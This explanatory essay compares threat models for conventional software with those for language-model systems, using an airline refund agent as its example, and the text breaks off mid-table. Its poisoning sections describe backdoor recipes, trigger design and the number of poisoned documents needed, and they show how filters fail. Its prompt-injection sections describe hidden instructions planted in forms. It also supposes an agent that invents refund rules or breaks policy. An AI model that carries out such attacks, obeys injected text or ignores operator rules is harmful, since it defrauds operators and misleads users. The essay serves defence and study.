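# Threat Models for AI Systems and Conventional Software: Data Integrity, Model Integrity and Policy Adherence

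## What a threat model is and what conventional security assumes

A threat model is a statement of what a system's designers want to protect, from whom or what, against which capabilities, and under which assumptions. Security engineers write one early because a defence only makes sense against a particular attack. The practice developed around conventional software, which people write line by line. Many organisations now also run AI systems built on language models, programs that learned to produce text from a very large number of examples. How much of the practice applies to these systems depends on what it assumed about software.

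*Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), which advises people who write Internet standards, defines a threat model by the capabilities an attacker is assumed to be able to use against a resource. NIST, the US standards agency, defines *threat modeling* more broadly in its glossary, as a form of risk assessment that covers both attack and defense.

Rescorla and Korver also use threat models to rule some threats out of scope. A sufficiently determined and well-funded attacker can break nearly anything, so designers have to state which attacks they won't defend against. In the usual Internet threat model, for example, designers assume that the two computers in a conversation have not been compromised and that the attacker has almost complete control of the network between them, and can read, delete, alter or forge any message on it. Encryption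 designed under that model protects messages well against a hostile network but doesn't protect them against a virus on one of the computers.

### The parts of a threat model

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes an airline booking system that illustrates the parts of a threat model. A reservation clerk may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the clerk can supply. A boarding clerk may also print the passenger list for the flights they are responsible for. The airline might withhold the list from reservation clerks so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management.

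The passenger list is the *asset*, the thing worth protecting. The *adversary* might be a bribed reservation clerk; Saltzer and Schroeder point out that the intruder is often an otherwise legitimate user. This adversary's *capabilities* are a valid login and some knowledge of the system. NIST defines the *attack surface* as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. Here it includes every command the clerk's terminal accepts. A *trust boundary* is a point where data or control passes between parts of a system that the designers trust to different degrees, such as the line between the terminal and the central computer. The *security policy* that the attack would break is that only boarding clerks may print passenger lists.

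Many organisations get their security policies wrong. In the textbook chapter *Multilevel security*, Anderson orders the design steps as threat model, policy, mechanism, and complains that engineers often neglect the policy. Anderson's example of a useless policy comes from an imaginary company, Megacorp, where data "shall be available only to those with a 'need-to-know'". Megacorp has not settled who decides which people need to know, or how. A usable policy is short and specific enough for an engineer to check whether a mechanism enforces it.

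Anderson also calls part of a system "trusted" if its failure could break the security policy. The term doesn't imply that the part is trustworthy, and designers try to keep the trusted part small.

Security writers disagree about whether a threat requires an attacker. Schneider (2007) describes threats as motivated and capable adversaries, and treats choosing them as the first step in building a secure system, but also lists threats ranging from unintentional blunders to nation-states. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) counts any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", that could harm the system. One clause of US federal law (govinfo) treats a violation of an organisation's security or acceptable-use policies as an incident, without mentioning an attacker. This disagreement did little harm when attackers caused most serious losses, but it matters more for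 a system that can cost its owner money without being attacked.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Saltzer and Schroeder sorted security violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification of it, and unauthorised denial of its use. Security engineers call the corresponding goals confidentiality, integrity and availability. In Schneider's formulation, a policy specifies who may learn what (confidentiality), which changes to the system and its outputs are allowed (integrity), and when the system must read inputs or produce outputs (availability). These goals can conflict. A computer that does nothing trivially satisfies a confidentiality policy because it reveals no information, but it provides no availability.

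Integrity is the hardest of these terms to define. Rescorla and Korver use data integrity narrowly, to mean that the data a recipient gets is the data the sender sent. Schneider's definition is much broader and covers much of ordinary program correctness, including whether a program computes the right output from its input. If a customer emails an airline a forged receipt over an encrypted connection, integrity in the narrow sense is preserved, since the airline received exactly what the customer sent. Conventional security mostly used the narrow sense and left the clerk who read the receipt to judge whether it was genuine.

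### The six STRIDE categories

Three goals are too coarse a checklist for examining a real design. Kohnfelder and Garg, then at Microsoft, proposed six categories of threat, whose initials spell STRIDE. Their paper circulated internally and, according to Shostack's *20 Years of STRIDE*, was not made public for more than a decade. In *Threat Modeling*, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues later paired each category with the security property it attacks. The examples below come from Kohnfelder and Garg and from a textbook chapter, *Microsoft Threat Modeling and Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025).

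| Category | Property under attack | Conventional example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication: users are who they claim to be | A web page imitates the login screen and collects the passwords that people type into it |
| Tampering | Integrity | An intruder changes the balance of an account |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation: nobody can plausibly deny what they did | A user denies having sent a message, and no signature exists to prove otherwise |
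| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | An eavesdropper reads unencrypted data as it crosses a network |
| Denial of service | Availability | Thousands of infected home computers flood a website with requests |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation: users do only what their role permits | An ordinary user exploits a programming error to run code as an administrator |

Hernan and colleagues apply the list by drawing a data flow diagram with four kinds of element: data flows, data stores, processes (running programs) and interactors (the people and outside systems at the edges). The analyst then adds the trust boundaries and examines each element in turn. A process can suffer all six threats. Data flows and data stores are open to tampering, disclosure and denial of service, while interactors can spoof and repudiate.

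Hernan and colleagues acknowledge that this proves nothing. Components that are safe individually may be unsafe together, often because joining them breaks an assumption that one of them relied on. The STRIDE categories also have gaps. For example, the 2025 chapter describes a medical device whose faulty configuration injures a patient, a harm that has no category of its own. Several groups have since extended STRIDE to AI systems.

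### Four assumptions about software

These methods rely on assumptions about how software behaves. Engineers seldom wrote them down as axioms, and all of them already had exceptions before anyone deployed a language model.

One assumption is that code is separate from data. Developers write the instructions, and the instructions process whatever users type. The classic breach is the buffer overflow, which Schneider explains. A programmer reserves a fixed region of memory for some input and assumes that the input will fit. An attacker sends something longer, and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory, including the address to which the program will return when it finishes the current routine. The program then jumps to an address the attacker chose, and the attacker has control. SQL injection is a similar attack on databases, in which the attacker types a command into a form field and the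 database runs it. The separation between code and data failed often and expensively, but each failure was a bug with a known remedy. As Schneider notes, the programmer did not need to assume that the input would fit, because the program could have checked its length before copying it.

Engineers also expect the same input to give the same result. A tester who finds an input that crashes a program can use it to reproduce the crash, change the code and confirm that the crash has gone. Real systems have never fully met this expectation. Many algorithms depend on timing, and Schneider describes how an attacker could flood a machine with work so that critical tasks run late and the algorithm goes wrong. A program that reads memory before writing to it will act on whatever was already there. Programmers regarded such behaviour as a defect to find and fix. Security engineers had a further reason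 to dislike it. Hernan and colleagues explain that a flaw with a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing by accident may be negligible in ordinary use, but an attacker will set up the exact conditions that trigger it.

A third belief is that people can find a flaw and patch it. In the routine the 2025 chapter describes, a named team judges how urgent each report is, programmers prepare a security release for each supported version, and the organisation files an entry in a public database so that other people's tools can recognise the affected versions. This works well enough that whole industries depend on it, but it is far from complete. Schneider thinks removing every error is probably unachievable because at some point the next bug costs too much to find. Configuration flaws differ between installations and are beyond the developers' control. A patch also helps only those who install it.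 In the 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax, attackers used an unpatched flaw in a web framework and exposed the personal information of 147 million people (Grofsky, 2025).

The last assumption is that somebody can specify correct behaviour. In the conventional view, described in Anderson's opening chapter, *What Is Security Engineering?*, software engineering makes certain things happen and security makes sure that others do not. The second task has always been harder because, as Saltzer and Schroeder observed, proving that a system prevents all unauthorised use requires showing that every possible threat has been anticipated. Customers seldom help, because they may never state their security requirements.

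Even rigorous specifications had gaps. In 1973 David Bell and Len LaPadula proposed a model for military computers that was precise enough to prove theorems about. Its two main rules were that a program may not read data above its own secrecy level and may not write data to a lower level. John McLean then described System Z, which followed both rules but let users ask an administrator to temporarily relabel any secret file as a low one, so everybody could read everything. Bell replied that the model did not permit label changes, and McLean answered that the rules did not include that restriction. In Anderson's account, the fix was to add a rule about when labels may change.

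In each of these cases, engineers knew what a violation looked like and could usually fix it in the code, the configuration or the rulebook. With a language model, it is often unclear where to fix a violation.

### The basic parts of an AI system

Developers build a language model from *training data*, typically a vast amount of text from the web, books and other sources. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts a very large set of numbers, the *weights*, to make the model better at predicting how a text continues. Developers then train it further on examples and feedback that show the behaviour they want. The finished weights are a file that anyone who has it can copy. They determine what the model does, but no programmer wrote them, and nobody can open the file and find a line of code that governs refunds, for example.

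A model responds to a *prompt*, which is all the text it receives, including the operator's standing instructions and the user's message. It produces its answer a small piece at a time, usually by random choice weighted toward likelier continuations, so the same prompt can yield different answers. Many systems also search a collection of documents for passages relevant to the request and add them to the prompt. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. It lets a model use information that was not in its training data or has changed since training.

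*Tools* are ordinary programs that the model can call. The model writes a request in an agreed format, and the surrounding software carries it out. An AI system that takes actions through tools, as well as producing text, is an *agent*.

Much of such a system is conventional software with conventional flaws. *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), commissioned by the UK's technology ministry, DSIT, classes a vulnerability as an AI vulnerability if it arises only because AI is present, and as a software vulnerability if it would persist without the AI. This test is useful, but it sorts vulnerabilities by cause better than by consequence. A stolen staff password is an ordinary software problem even when the thief uses it to rewrite the documents that a model reads.

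### An airline's refund agent

Suppose an airline like Saltzer and Schroeder's now has an AI agent to handle refunds. A customer writes to the refunds address and may attach a receipt or a doctor's note. The agent's software puts the email and the text of any attachment into a prompt with the airline's standing instructions. It then searches the airline's store of refund rules and adds the passages that seem relevant. The model writes a reply and, if it concludes that the customer is due a refund, a payment request. A separate payment program pays refunds of $500 or less and passes requests for larger ones to a member of staff.

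The clearest trust boundary is between the customer and the airline. The airline can check which account an email came from, but it cannot vouch for the contents of the email or the attachment.

Another boundary separates the airline from the company that supplies the model's weights. The supplier took much of its training data from people on the web whom neither company could identify.

The path from the rules store to the agent is inside the airline. Hernan and colleagues discuss a similar internal flow in their worked example. A strict theorist would leave it alone because both ends are trusted, while a practitioner would answer that anything can fail. Hernan and colleagues sympathise with both views and base the amount of effort on exposure. Here, exposure depends on who can edit the rules and whether any of the text came from outside the airline.

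Another boundary lies between the model and the payment program, where the model's text can trigger a payment. The payment program is a deterministic control, a check outside the model that always gives the same result for the same action. But it checks only the amount. The model alone decides whether the customer deserves the refund, so it is trusted in Anderson's sense, meaning that its failure can break the security policy.

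The agent can go wrong in four ways that concern data integrity, model integrity (whether the model is the one its developers intended) and policy adherence (how consistently the system follows its operator's rules):

- *A poisoned source.* Somebody plants misleading material in the training data, in the rules store or in an attachment, and the agent pays out because of it.
- *A corrupted model.* The weights that the airline runs are not the ones the supplier meant to deliver, or they contain hidden behaviour that the supplier never intended.
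- *An invented rule.* The agent promises a customer a refund under a rule that the airline never had, though nobody has attacked anything.
- *A known rule not followed.* The correct rule is in the prompt, and the agent issues a payment that the rule forbids. A customer may have talked it into doing so, or it may simply have gone wrong that time.

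## Data integrity and the poisoning of training data

A poisoned source can mislead the airline's refund agent even if nobody alters a file after the supplier stores it. This is a problem for conventional security, whose models of data integrity mainly govern what happens to data already inside the system.

### Who may change data, and by what procedure

Early work on military computer security was mostly about who could read secret files, but Kenneth Biba asked who should be able to change them. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which sets out his model, gives the example of a database of interstate transport routes. Many people can safely read it, but very few should be able to edit it because military planners would depend on it in an emergency, and a secrecy label cannot express both requirements.

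Biba's solution is to give every file and every running program an integrity level. A file's level reflects the damage that sabotaging it could do, and a program's level reflects how far the organisation trusts its user. The strict version of the policy has two main rules, which turn Bell and LaPadula's secrecy rules upside down:

- A program may read a file only if the file's level is at least as high as the program's.
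- A program may write to a file only if the file's level is no higher than the program's.

The rule on writing blocks direct sabotage, and the rule on reading blocks indirect sabotage, where a trusted program that reads bad data can do the damage itself. Biba compares indirect sabotage to poisoning somebody's food, as opposed to attacking them with a knife.

Strict rules make many files unreadable, so Biba also describes looser policies. Under the low-water mark policy, a program may read anything, but its level drops to match any less trustworthy data it reads. Under the ring policy, levels never change and programs may read anything, but each program must check what it reads.

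In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson argued that businesses need a different kind of security policy because they worry more about fraud and mistakes than about spies. Katzke and Ruthberg (1989), in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, summarise the Clark–Wilson policy as well-formed transactions, separation of duties and an audit trail. In a well-formed transaction, staff change the ledger only through approved procedures, such as one that records a refund and reduces the cash balance in the same step. The system keeps a list of who may run which procedure on which data. Separation of duties means that the person who approves a refund cannot also pay it, so fraud takes two people. The audit trail lets an investigator reconstruct what happened.

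Clark and Wilson recognized that a computer cannot tell whether its records match the world. A stock database can be internally consistent while the warehouse is half empty, so somebody has to count the boxes. They also required an approved procedure to turn every possible input from outside into a valid record or reject it. Programmers can write such a procedure for a date field, but nobody knows how to write one for a web page.

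### A dataset that passes every check

Suppose that in March somebody fills several travel forums with posts claiming that airlines must refund any ticket if the customer mentions a bereavement. In April a data company copies the forums, computes a cryptographic hash of each page (a short code that changes if any character on the page changes) and signs the list of hashes. In June the company that supplies an airline's model checks the signature and the hashes, finds no discrepancy and starts training.

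Nobody has altered this data since the data company collected it, so its integrity is perfect in the narrow sense, even though it contains false posts. The forged receipt sent over an encrypted connection posed the same problem, but a clerk read that receipt, whereas nobody reads billions of web pages.

Biba's model might have helped, depending on how the data was labelled. Its guarantees hold only if people assign integrity levels properly, and MITRE leaves that job to somebody outside the system. An anonymous forum post should be labelled low-integrity. The strict policy would then prevent a highly trusted model from learning from the post. The low-water mark policy would allow it, but the finished model would drop to the same low level and could no longer write to anything at a higher level, such as the airline's payment records.

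This is a reasonable verdict on a model trained on the open web. Few developers could adopt the strict policy, because they would lose most of their training text. Their practice is closest to the ring policy, in which the model may learn from any data and the developer is responsible for checking it. The policy's effectiveness therefore depends heavily on how well developers can check the data.

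### How poisoning works

Data poisoning means placing material in the data a model learns from in order to change its behaviour. A typical attack goes like this:

1. The attacker gets access to a source. It may be a public website, the feedback a company collects from users, or the work of a contractor who writes training examples. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of the field, count Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a real case. Tay learned from conversations with users, and it learned offensive statements.
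2. The attacker inserts samples that link something, such as a topic or a phrase, to the behaviour they want.
3. The developer collects these samples along with everything else and trains the model. Training works exactly as designed, adjusting the weights to fit all the text, including the attacker's.
4. The finished model behaves differently, either all the time or when a particular input appears.

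Poisoning training data involves no software bug at any step, so there is no faulty code to patch. Hostile text that an agent reads at run time is a separate problem because it does not change the model's weights.

Cinà and colleagues write poisoning as an optimisation problem with two levels, one nested inside the other. In simplified notation:

> **Attacker:** choose P from Δ to maximise A(ŵ)
>
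> **Developer:** ŵ = the w that minimises T(D ∪ P, w)

D is the clean training data and P is the poison, so D ∪ P is the combined dataset that the developer trains on. Δ is the set of all poisons that the attacker could insert, for example any 250 documents that look like web pages. The letter w stands for any possible setting of the model's weights. T is the training loss, a number that is high when the model fits its training data badly. The developer searches for the weights that minimize T, and ŵ is the result. A is the attacker's score for the finished model. The attacker can influence ŵ only by changing P, because the developer does the training.

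The form of A depends on what the attacker wants. Let L(X, ŵ) be the trained model's average error on a set of examples X. Let V be ordinary test examples with correct answers. Let G be a few inputs the attacker cares about, paired with the answers the attacker wants, and let Gₜ be inputs that contain a trigger, paired in the same way.

| Kind of poisoning | Attacker's score A(ŵ) | What a refund agent would do |
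|---|---|---|
| Broad degradation | L(V, ŵ) | Handle all sorts of claims badly |
| Targeted error | −L(G, ŵ) | Misjudge claims about one particular fare |
| Backdoor | −L(Gₜ, ŵ) − L(V, ŵ) | Work normally until a claim contains a certain phrase, then approve it |

The minus signs mean that the attacker wants a small error on those examples. In the backdoor row, the term −L(V, ŵ) means that the attacker wants the model to stay accurate on ordinary inputs, so that routine testing finds nothing wrong.

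NIST calls broad degradation "availability poisoning" because the system becomes useless to its legitimate users. In the scheme that Cinà and colleagues use, an integrity violation is an attack that evades detection while the system keeps working normally. This differs from both Biba's meaning of integrity and the sense of an unaltered file, so people who discuss "integrity attacks" on AI systems may mean different things by the term.

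The formula describes attackers' goals better than their methods, because scoring a single choice of P exactly requires training a whole model. An attacker can train a smaller substitute and hope that the result carries over, but in experiments on large language models, researchers mostly generate the poison from a simple recipe and test whether it works.

### Early attacks on web-scale datasets

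In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used two attacks to show that getting access to training data was cheap. Both attacks feature prominently in joint guidance on AI data security that six government agencies from the US, the UK, Australia and New Zealand issued in May 2025 (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025).

An attack that the agencies call split-view poisoning exploits datasets that are lists of web addresses. Curators check the content when they compile the list, but developers download the content later, when some of the domains have expired. Anyone who buys an expired domain can put new content at the old address. Buying enough domains for effective poisoning often cost about $1,000, and $60 was enough for one large image dataset.

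The other attack, frontrunning, exploits the predictable timing of the content snapshots that Wikipedia publishes twice a month. Someone who makes a malicious edit shortly before a snapshot can get it into the published copy before volunteer editors remove it. The researchers estimated that an attacker could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

Both attacks have decent remedies. Curators can publish a hash of each item when they list it, so that content substituted later won't match. Wikipedia can take its snapshots in random order, or hold new edits until somebody has reviewed them. But these remedies need either a trusted original to compare against or a trusted reviewer, and an ordinary web crawl has neither.

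### The number of documents an attacker needs

Researchers used to state the amount of poison an attack needs as a share of the training data, such as 0.1%. If that share is fixed, poisoning should get harder as models grow, because developers train larger models on more text and an attacker would have to poison more documents.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found otherwise in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). Each model was trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. The researchers inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in this text.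 Each document started with up to 1,000 characters of normal text, followed by a fixed trigger string and several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

The researchers measured the attack's effect by comparing the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is roughly how unpredictable a text is, and gibberish scores very high. They counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50. With 250 documents, perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training for every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed. They trained 72 models in all, including some on half or double the usual amount of text, and repeated every configuration three times.

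This result is odd given the amounts of data involved. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The smallest model trained on 12 billion tokens (600 million parameters × 20 tokens per parameter) and the largest on 260 billion (13 billion × 20).

| Model | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share | Documents needed if the share had to be 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
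| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

The largest model needed no more than 250 poisoned documents. If success depended on their share of the training data, it would have needed about 5,400 to match the share that worked on the smallest model. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the smaller share. Bigger datasets help attackers by giving them more places to insert the same few documents.

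The pattern also held in other settings. The team planted a trigger that made an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, and varied the poisoned share of the training data from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model was trained on. When the team poisoned the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

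The figure of 250 documents nevertheless comes from a very easy test. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it without further training, but it is a simple behaviour that few attackers would gain much from. They left open whether more complicated behaviour needs more documents. They also did not give the poisoned models the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and in the English-to-German test, additional clean training slowly weakened the trigger. Their evidence for a constant count is strong over the range they tested, a roughly twentyfold difference in training data, but the leading commercial models are far larger than 13 billion parameters.

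### Follow-up experiments in 2026

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a harmful behaviour, a backdoor meant to make an agent issue a command of the attacker's choosing. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They also included the later training, using only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer.

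The backdoor survived. When the trigger was a kind of text that could occur naturally in a user's request, the largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle-sized agent and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string, the largest agent's rate was only 10.5%. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a developer who ran only those tests would have had no reason to suspect poisoning.

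The attack became much weaker with less poisoned data. With 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to make models produce gibberish, and the effect was far larger. The two teams measured different things, but it would be a mistake to quote 250 as the number of documents that can take over an agent. The new results also don't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters for this kind of backdoor, because Hu and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount of text.

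The evidence conflicts on whether clean training removes a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning about 90 (2%) of the examples that teach a model to refuse produced a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. A later round of clean preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, deactivated it. Preference training barely affected the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted, even though both teams drew on the same public collection of safety examples. One possible explanation, which neither experiment tested, is that those examples teach a model to refuse harmful requests, which directly opposes the first backdoor but has little to do with the computer commands involved in the second.

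A separate question is whether poison posted on the web reaches a training set at all, since developers throw away most of what they crawl. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments that strangers leave on other people's web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages in a large public crawl. In simulations, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived when software extracted the text from the page, and 5.5% of those survived a standard set of filters:

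> 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the training set would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. Advertisements, by contrast, never reached the extracted text.

I would treat the estimate as closer to a ceiling than a forecast.

 

The team did not post to live sites, many of which block automated comments. The comments also averaged under 40 words, while the documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. 250 comments may therefore have much less effect than 250 documents.

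Graf and colleagues also tested whether such text changes a model by training models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on passages favouring one company over a competitor. When the passages made up 0.1% of the training data, the raw models' preference for the favoured company rose by about 20 percentage points. After clean instruction training, the smallest model kept about 40% of that effect and the two largest kept less than 15%. Larger models therefore retained less of the bias in this experiment, although they retained a backdoor more strongly in the agent experiment. This evidence does not support the claim that bigger models are always easier to poison.

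### What the defences can establish

Hashes show that data has not changed since it was hashed, and signatures show that the holder of a particular key vouched for it. They stop split-view poisoning and expose an employee's covert edits to a stored dataset. The Australian Cyber Security Centre guidance also recommends that anyone who revises a dataset sign the revision, much as Clark and Wilson called for an audit trail. None of these measures shows whether a page was true or harmless when the crawler collected it, so every signature can be valid even if the page was false or harmful, as in the travel forum case.

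Provenance records show where each item came from and what has happened to it since. The agencies recommend keeping them in a signed ledger that nobody can rewrite. Biba described a similar system that records the least trustworthy source that could have influenced each file, without blocking anything. With provenance records, a developer can leave out anonymous pages or, when a source turns out to be bad, trace everything else that came from it.

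But a known source is not necessarily reliable. A comment on a respectable news site appears under the site's address even though a stranger wrote it, so Graf and colleagues propose separating comments from the main page and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post. If poisoned data is traced only after training, deleting it from the dataset does not change the model's weights, so the developer has to retrain the model or try to train the behaviour away. Finding a backdoor in a trained model without knowing the trigger is even harder.

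Filtering is the only one of these defences based on the content itself. The filters that Graf and colleagues tested removed about 94% of the pages with poisoned comments, but also about 93% of the pages with ordinary comments. They were built to select well-written English pages, so they don't remove well-written lies on those pages.

A filter would also have to catch nearly all the poisoned documents. If an attacker gets 5,000 documents into a crawl and the filter catches 95% of them, 250 remain. Hu and colleagues point out that their poison reads like ordinary technical writing, which leaves little for a filter to detect. Souly and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues in which a model learned a response to a prompt that never appeared in its training data, so searching the data for that prompt would have found nothing. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before using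 it for training. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the misleading claims.

Deduplication removes repeated copies of a document from a dataset. It helps against crude flooding, but it made no difference to the comment attack, presumably because the pages around the comments were all different. It is also in tension with another recommendation in the Australian Cyber Security Centre guidance, which is to trust a piece of web data only if it appears on many different sites. That recommendation treats the kind of repetition that deduplication removes as evidence of reliability. An attacker with automated posting tools can repeat the same content in varied wording, which may pass both checks.

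The agencies also suggest adding clean data to "outnumber" the poison so that the model forgets it. Results that Souly and colleagues published five months later count against this advice, at least for backdoors. In their experiments, 250 poisoned documents were still enough to backdoor models trained on twice the usual amount of clean text. Training on clean data after the poisoning did help somewhat, but that is a different measure from mixing in more clean data at the start.

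The agencies call filtering "a best-effort endeavor" and say they cannot prescribe precise methods for it. They advise organisations that cannot vet web-crawled data to avoid it until better trust infrastructure exists. They also want suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material. A supplier could honestly certify the travel forum dataset, because nobody knew about the posts.

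Since nobody can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before it takes them, by restricting its permissions or asking a person to confirm risky actions. The airline's $500 limit, for example, would not stop the agent from approving false bereavement claims, but it would cap the loss on each one.

### Stale and drifting data

Data can also go wrong without an attacker. Suppose the airline shortens its refund window from 30 days to 14 and nobody updates the rules store. The old rule is authentic and correctly signed, and it was true when it was written, but the agent will pay claims that it should refuse. The remedy for stale data like this is to give each document an owner and a review date.

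Drift is a change in a system's inputs relative to the data it learned from. If the airline starts selling package holidays, customers will send hotel claims, a type the agent's developers never tested. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance treats drift as normal and recommends monitoring inputs and outputs, and retraining regularly.

The agencies' rule of thumb is that gradual change suggests drift and abrupt change suggests an attack. This is a reasonable way to start an investigation, but it is not reliable enough to settle one. One of the agencies' own examples of drift, a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, is an abrupt change. A backdoor attack causes no visible change in accuracy until someone supplies the trigger.

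## Untrusted input and the missing line between data and instructions

An attacker may be able to get money from the airline's refund agent with a single message, without access to its training data. The agent must read customers' emails and attachments to do its job, but the people who wrote them have no authority to give it orders. Such content is *untrusted input*, and *prompt injection* happens when a language model treats it as an instruction. OWASP, a non-profit group that ranks software security risks, puts prompt injection first on its list for language-model applications, though few security practitioners name it when researchers ask what worries them.

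Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack on databases through form fields. Web developers have a reliable remedy for SQL injection, and many expect it to work against prompt injection too.

### Why parameterised queries work

Suppose the airline has a web page where customers type a booking reference to check on a refund. A careless programmer builds the database query by joining pieces of text:

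```
query = "SELECT status FROM refunds WHERE booking = '" + typed + "'"
```

A customer who types `K7Q2` gets one record. A customer who types `x' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation mark early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every refund on file. A careful programmer writes a parameterised query instead:

```
query = "SELECT status FROM refunds WHERE booking = ?"
run(query, typed)
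```

The database engine works out the structure of this query while the question mark is still an empty slot. It inserts the customer's text only afterwards, when nothing in that text can be run as a command. The hostile text is treated as a booking reference that matches no record. This remedy works for any text, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that developers did not solve SQL injection by getting better at recognising malicious queries.

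However, the query only keeps data from becoming a command and doesn't ensure that the data was submitted honestly. A customer who types somebody else's genuine booking reference will see that person's refund unless the program also checks who owns the booking.

The refund agent's prompt resembles the careless version because it puts the airline's instructions and the customer's email into one piece of text. Programmers can put a heading above the email, wrap it in tags or warn the model not to obey it. These measures help, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that they do not create a hard security boundary. English has no grammar that separates instructions from data, and the software does not fix the meaning of the airline's instructions before the email arrives.

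A dishonest customer could therefore include a passage that looks like a notice from the airline's management, and the agent might apply it as if it were a refund rule. A firm that prepares claims for travellers could also hide such a passage in its forms without the customer's knowledge, in lettering too faint for a person to notice. Security writers often call this *indirect* prompt injection, because the attacker only writes something that the AI system later reads and never interacts with the system itself.

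### The National Cyber Security Centre's argument

David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, warned developers in December 2025 that the comparison is dangerous. David C is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and the argument has four steps:

1. SQL injection is curable because database engines handle data and instructions differently, so developers can enforce the separation.
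2. Language models have no such separation. They process tokens and predict the next one.
3. Prompt injection may therefore never have a complete remedy.
4. Designers should therefore concentrate on reducing the likelihood and the consequences of attacks.

The claim about SQL injection is sound, although the fix took a long time to spread. Attackers were using SQL injection in the 1990s, and by David C's account the attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had started relying on databases without protecting them. Safer defaults made the attack rare only after years of break-ins. David C fears that companies are now building language models into their products just as carelessly, this time with no equivalent of the parameterised query to protect them.

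A language model receives both instructions and data as tokens, but a shared format does not by itself prevent a system from separating them. A conventional computer's memory also holds code and data as the same kind of bits, which buffer overflow attacks exploited. Engineers responded by marking regions of memory as data and having the processor refuse to run them. The processor checks the mark every time, whatever the memory contains. In a language model, however, a label such as "this is the customer's email" is one more input to the calculation that produces the next token, and other text in the prompt can outweigh it.

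*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) turns this intuition into a proof that perfect prevention is impossible in models as they are currently built. The proof has three parts. First, once a model has converted all its input into the same internal form, it cannot reliably recover who wrote which piece. Second, every piece, including the untrusted ones, can influence what the model does next. Third, training can cover only a finite number of the endless ways to phrase the same instruction.

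The proof rules out a perfect defence, but few conventional defences are perfect either, and it doesn't estimate how often attacks will succeed. It also leaves room for models with a different design. For example, researchers have proposed marking parts of the prompt as non-executable or building provenance into how a model weighs its input. David C also allows for this, referring to *current* language models and writing only that there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never have a proper fix.

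### How often injection succeeds

Whether an incomplete remedy is good enough depends partly on how well it performs in tests. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) gives results for several kinds of agent.

Gray Swan, a security company, runs public competitions in which people try to inject instructions into leading models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), a team that includes staff of Gray Swan, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and the US and UK governments' AI testing bodies, describe one such competition. Gray Swan chose 1,804 submitted attacks that transferred well from one model to another, and it replays them against newer models in 37 scenarios. An attacker who gets 15 attempts at Fable 5.1 succeeds 1.0% of the time. The lowest success rate against another company's model was 9.2%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most of the others fell between 24% and 53%.

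The other tests use attacks developed for the test scenarios or against earlier Claude models. In the table, "safeguards" means extra software that checks what the agent reads for signs of injection. In the browser test, the safeguards also check the agent's actions.

| Setting | Attempts | Successes without safeguards | Successes with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code, with a newly strengthened automated attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 56.87% of attempts, 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 scenarios |
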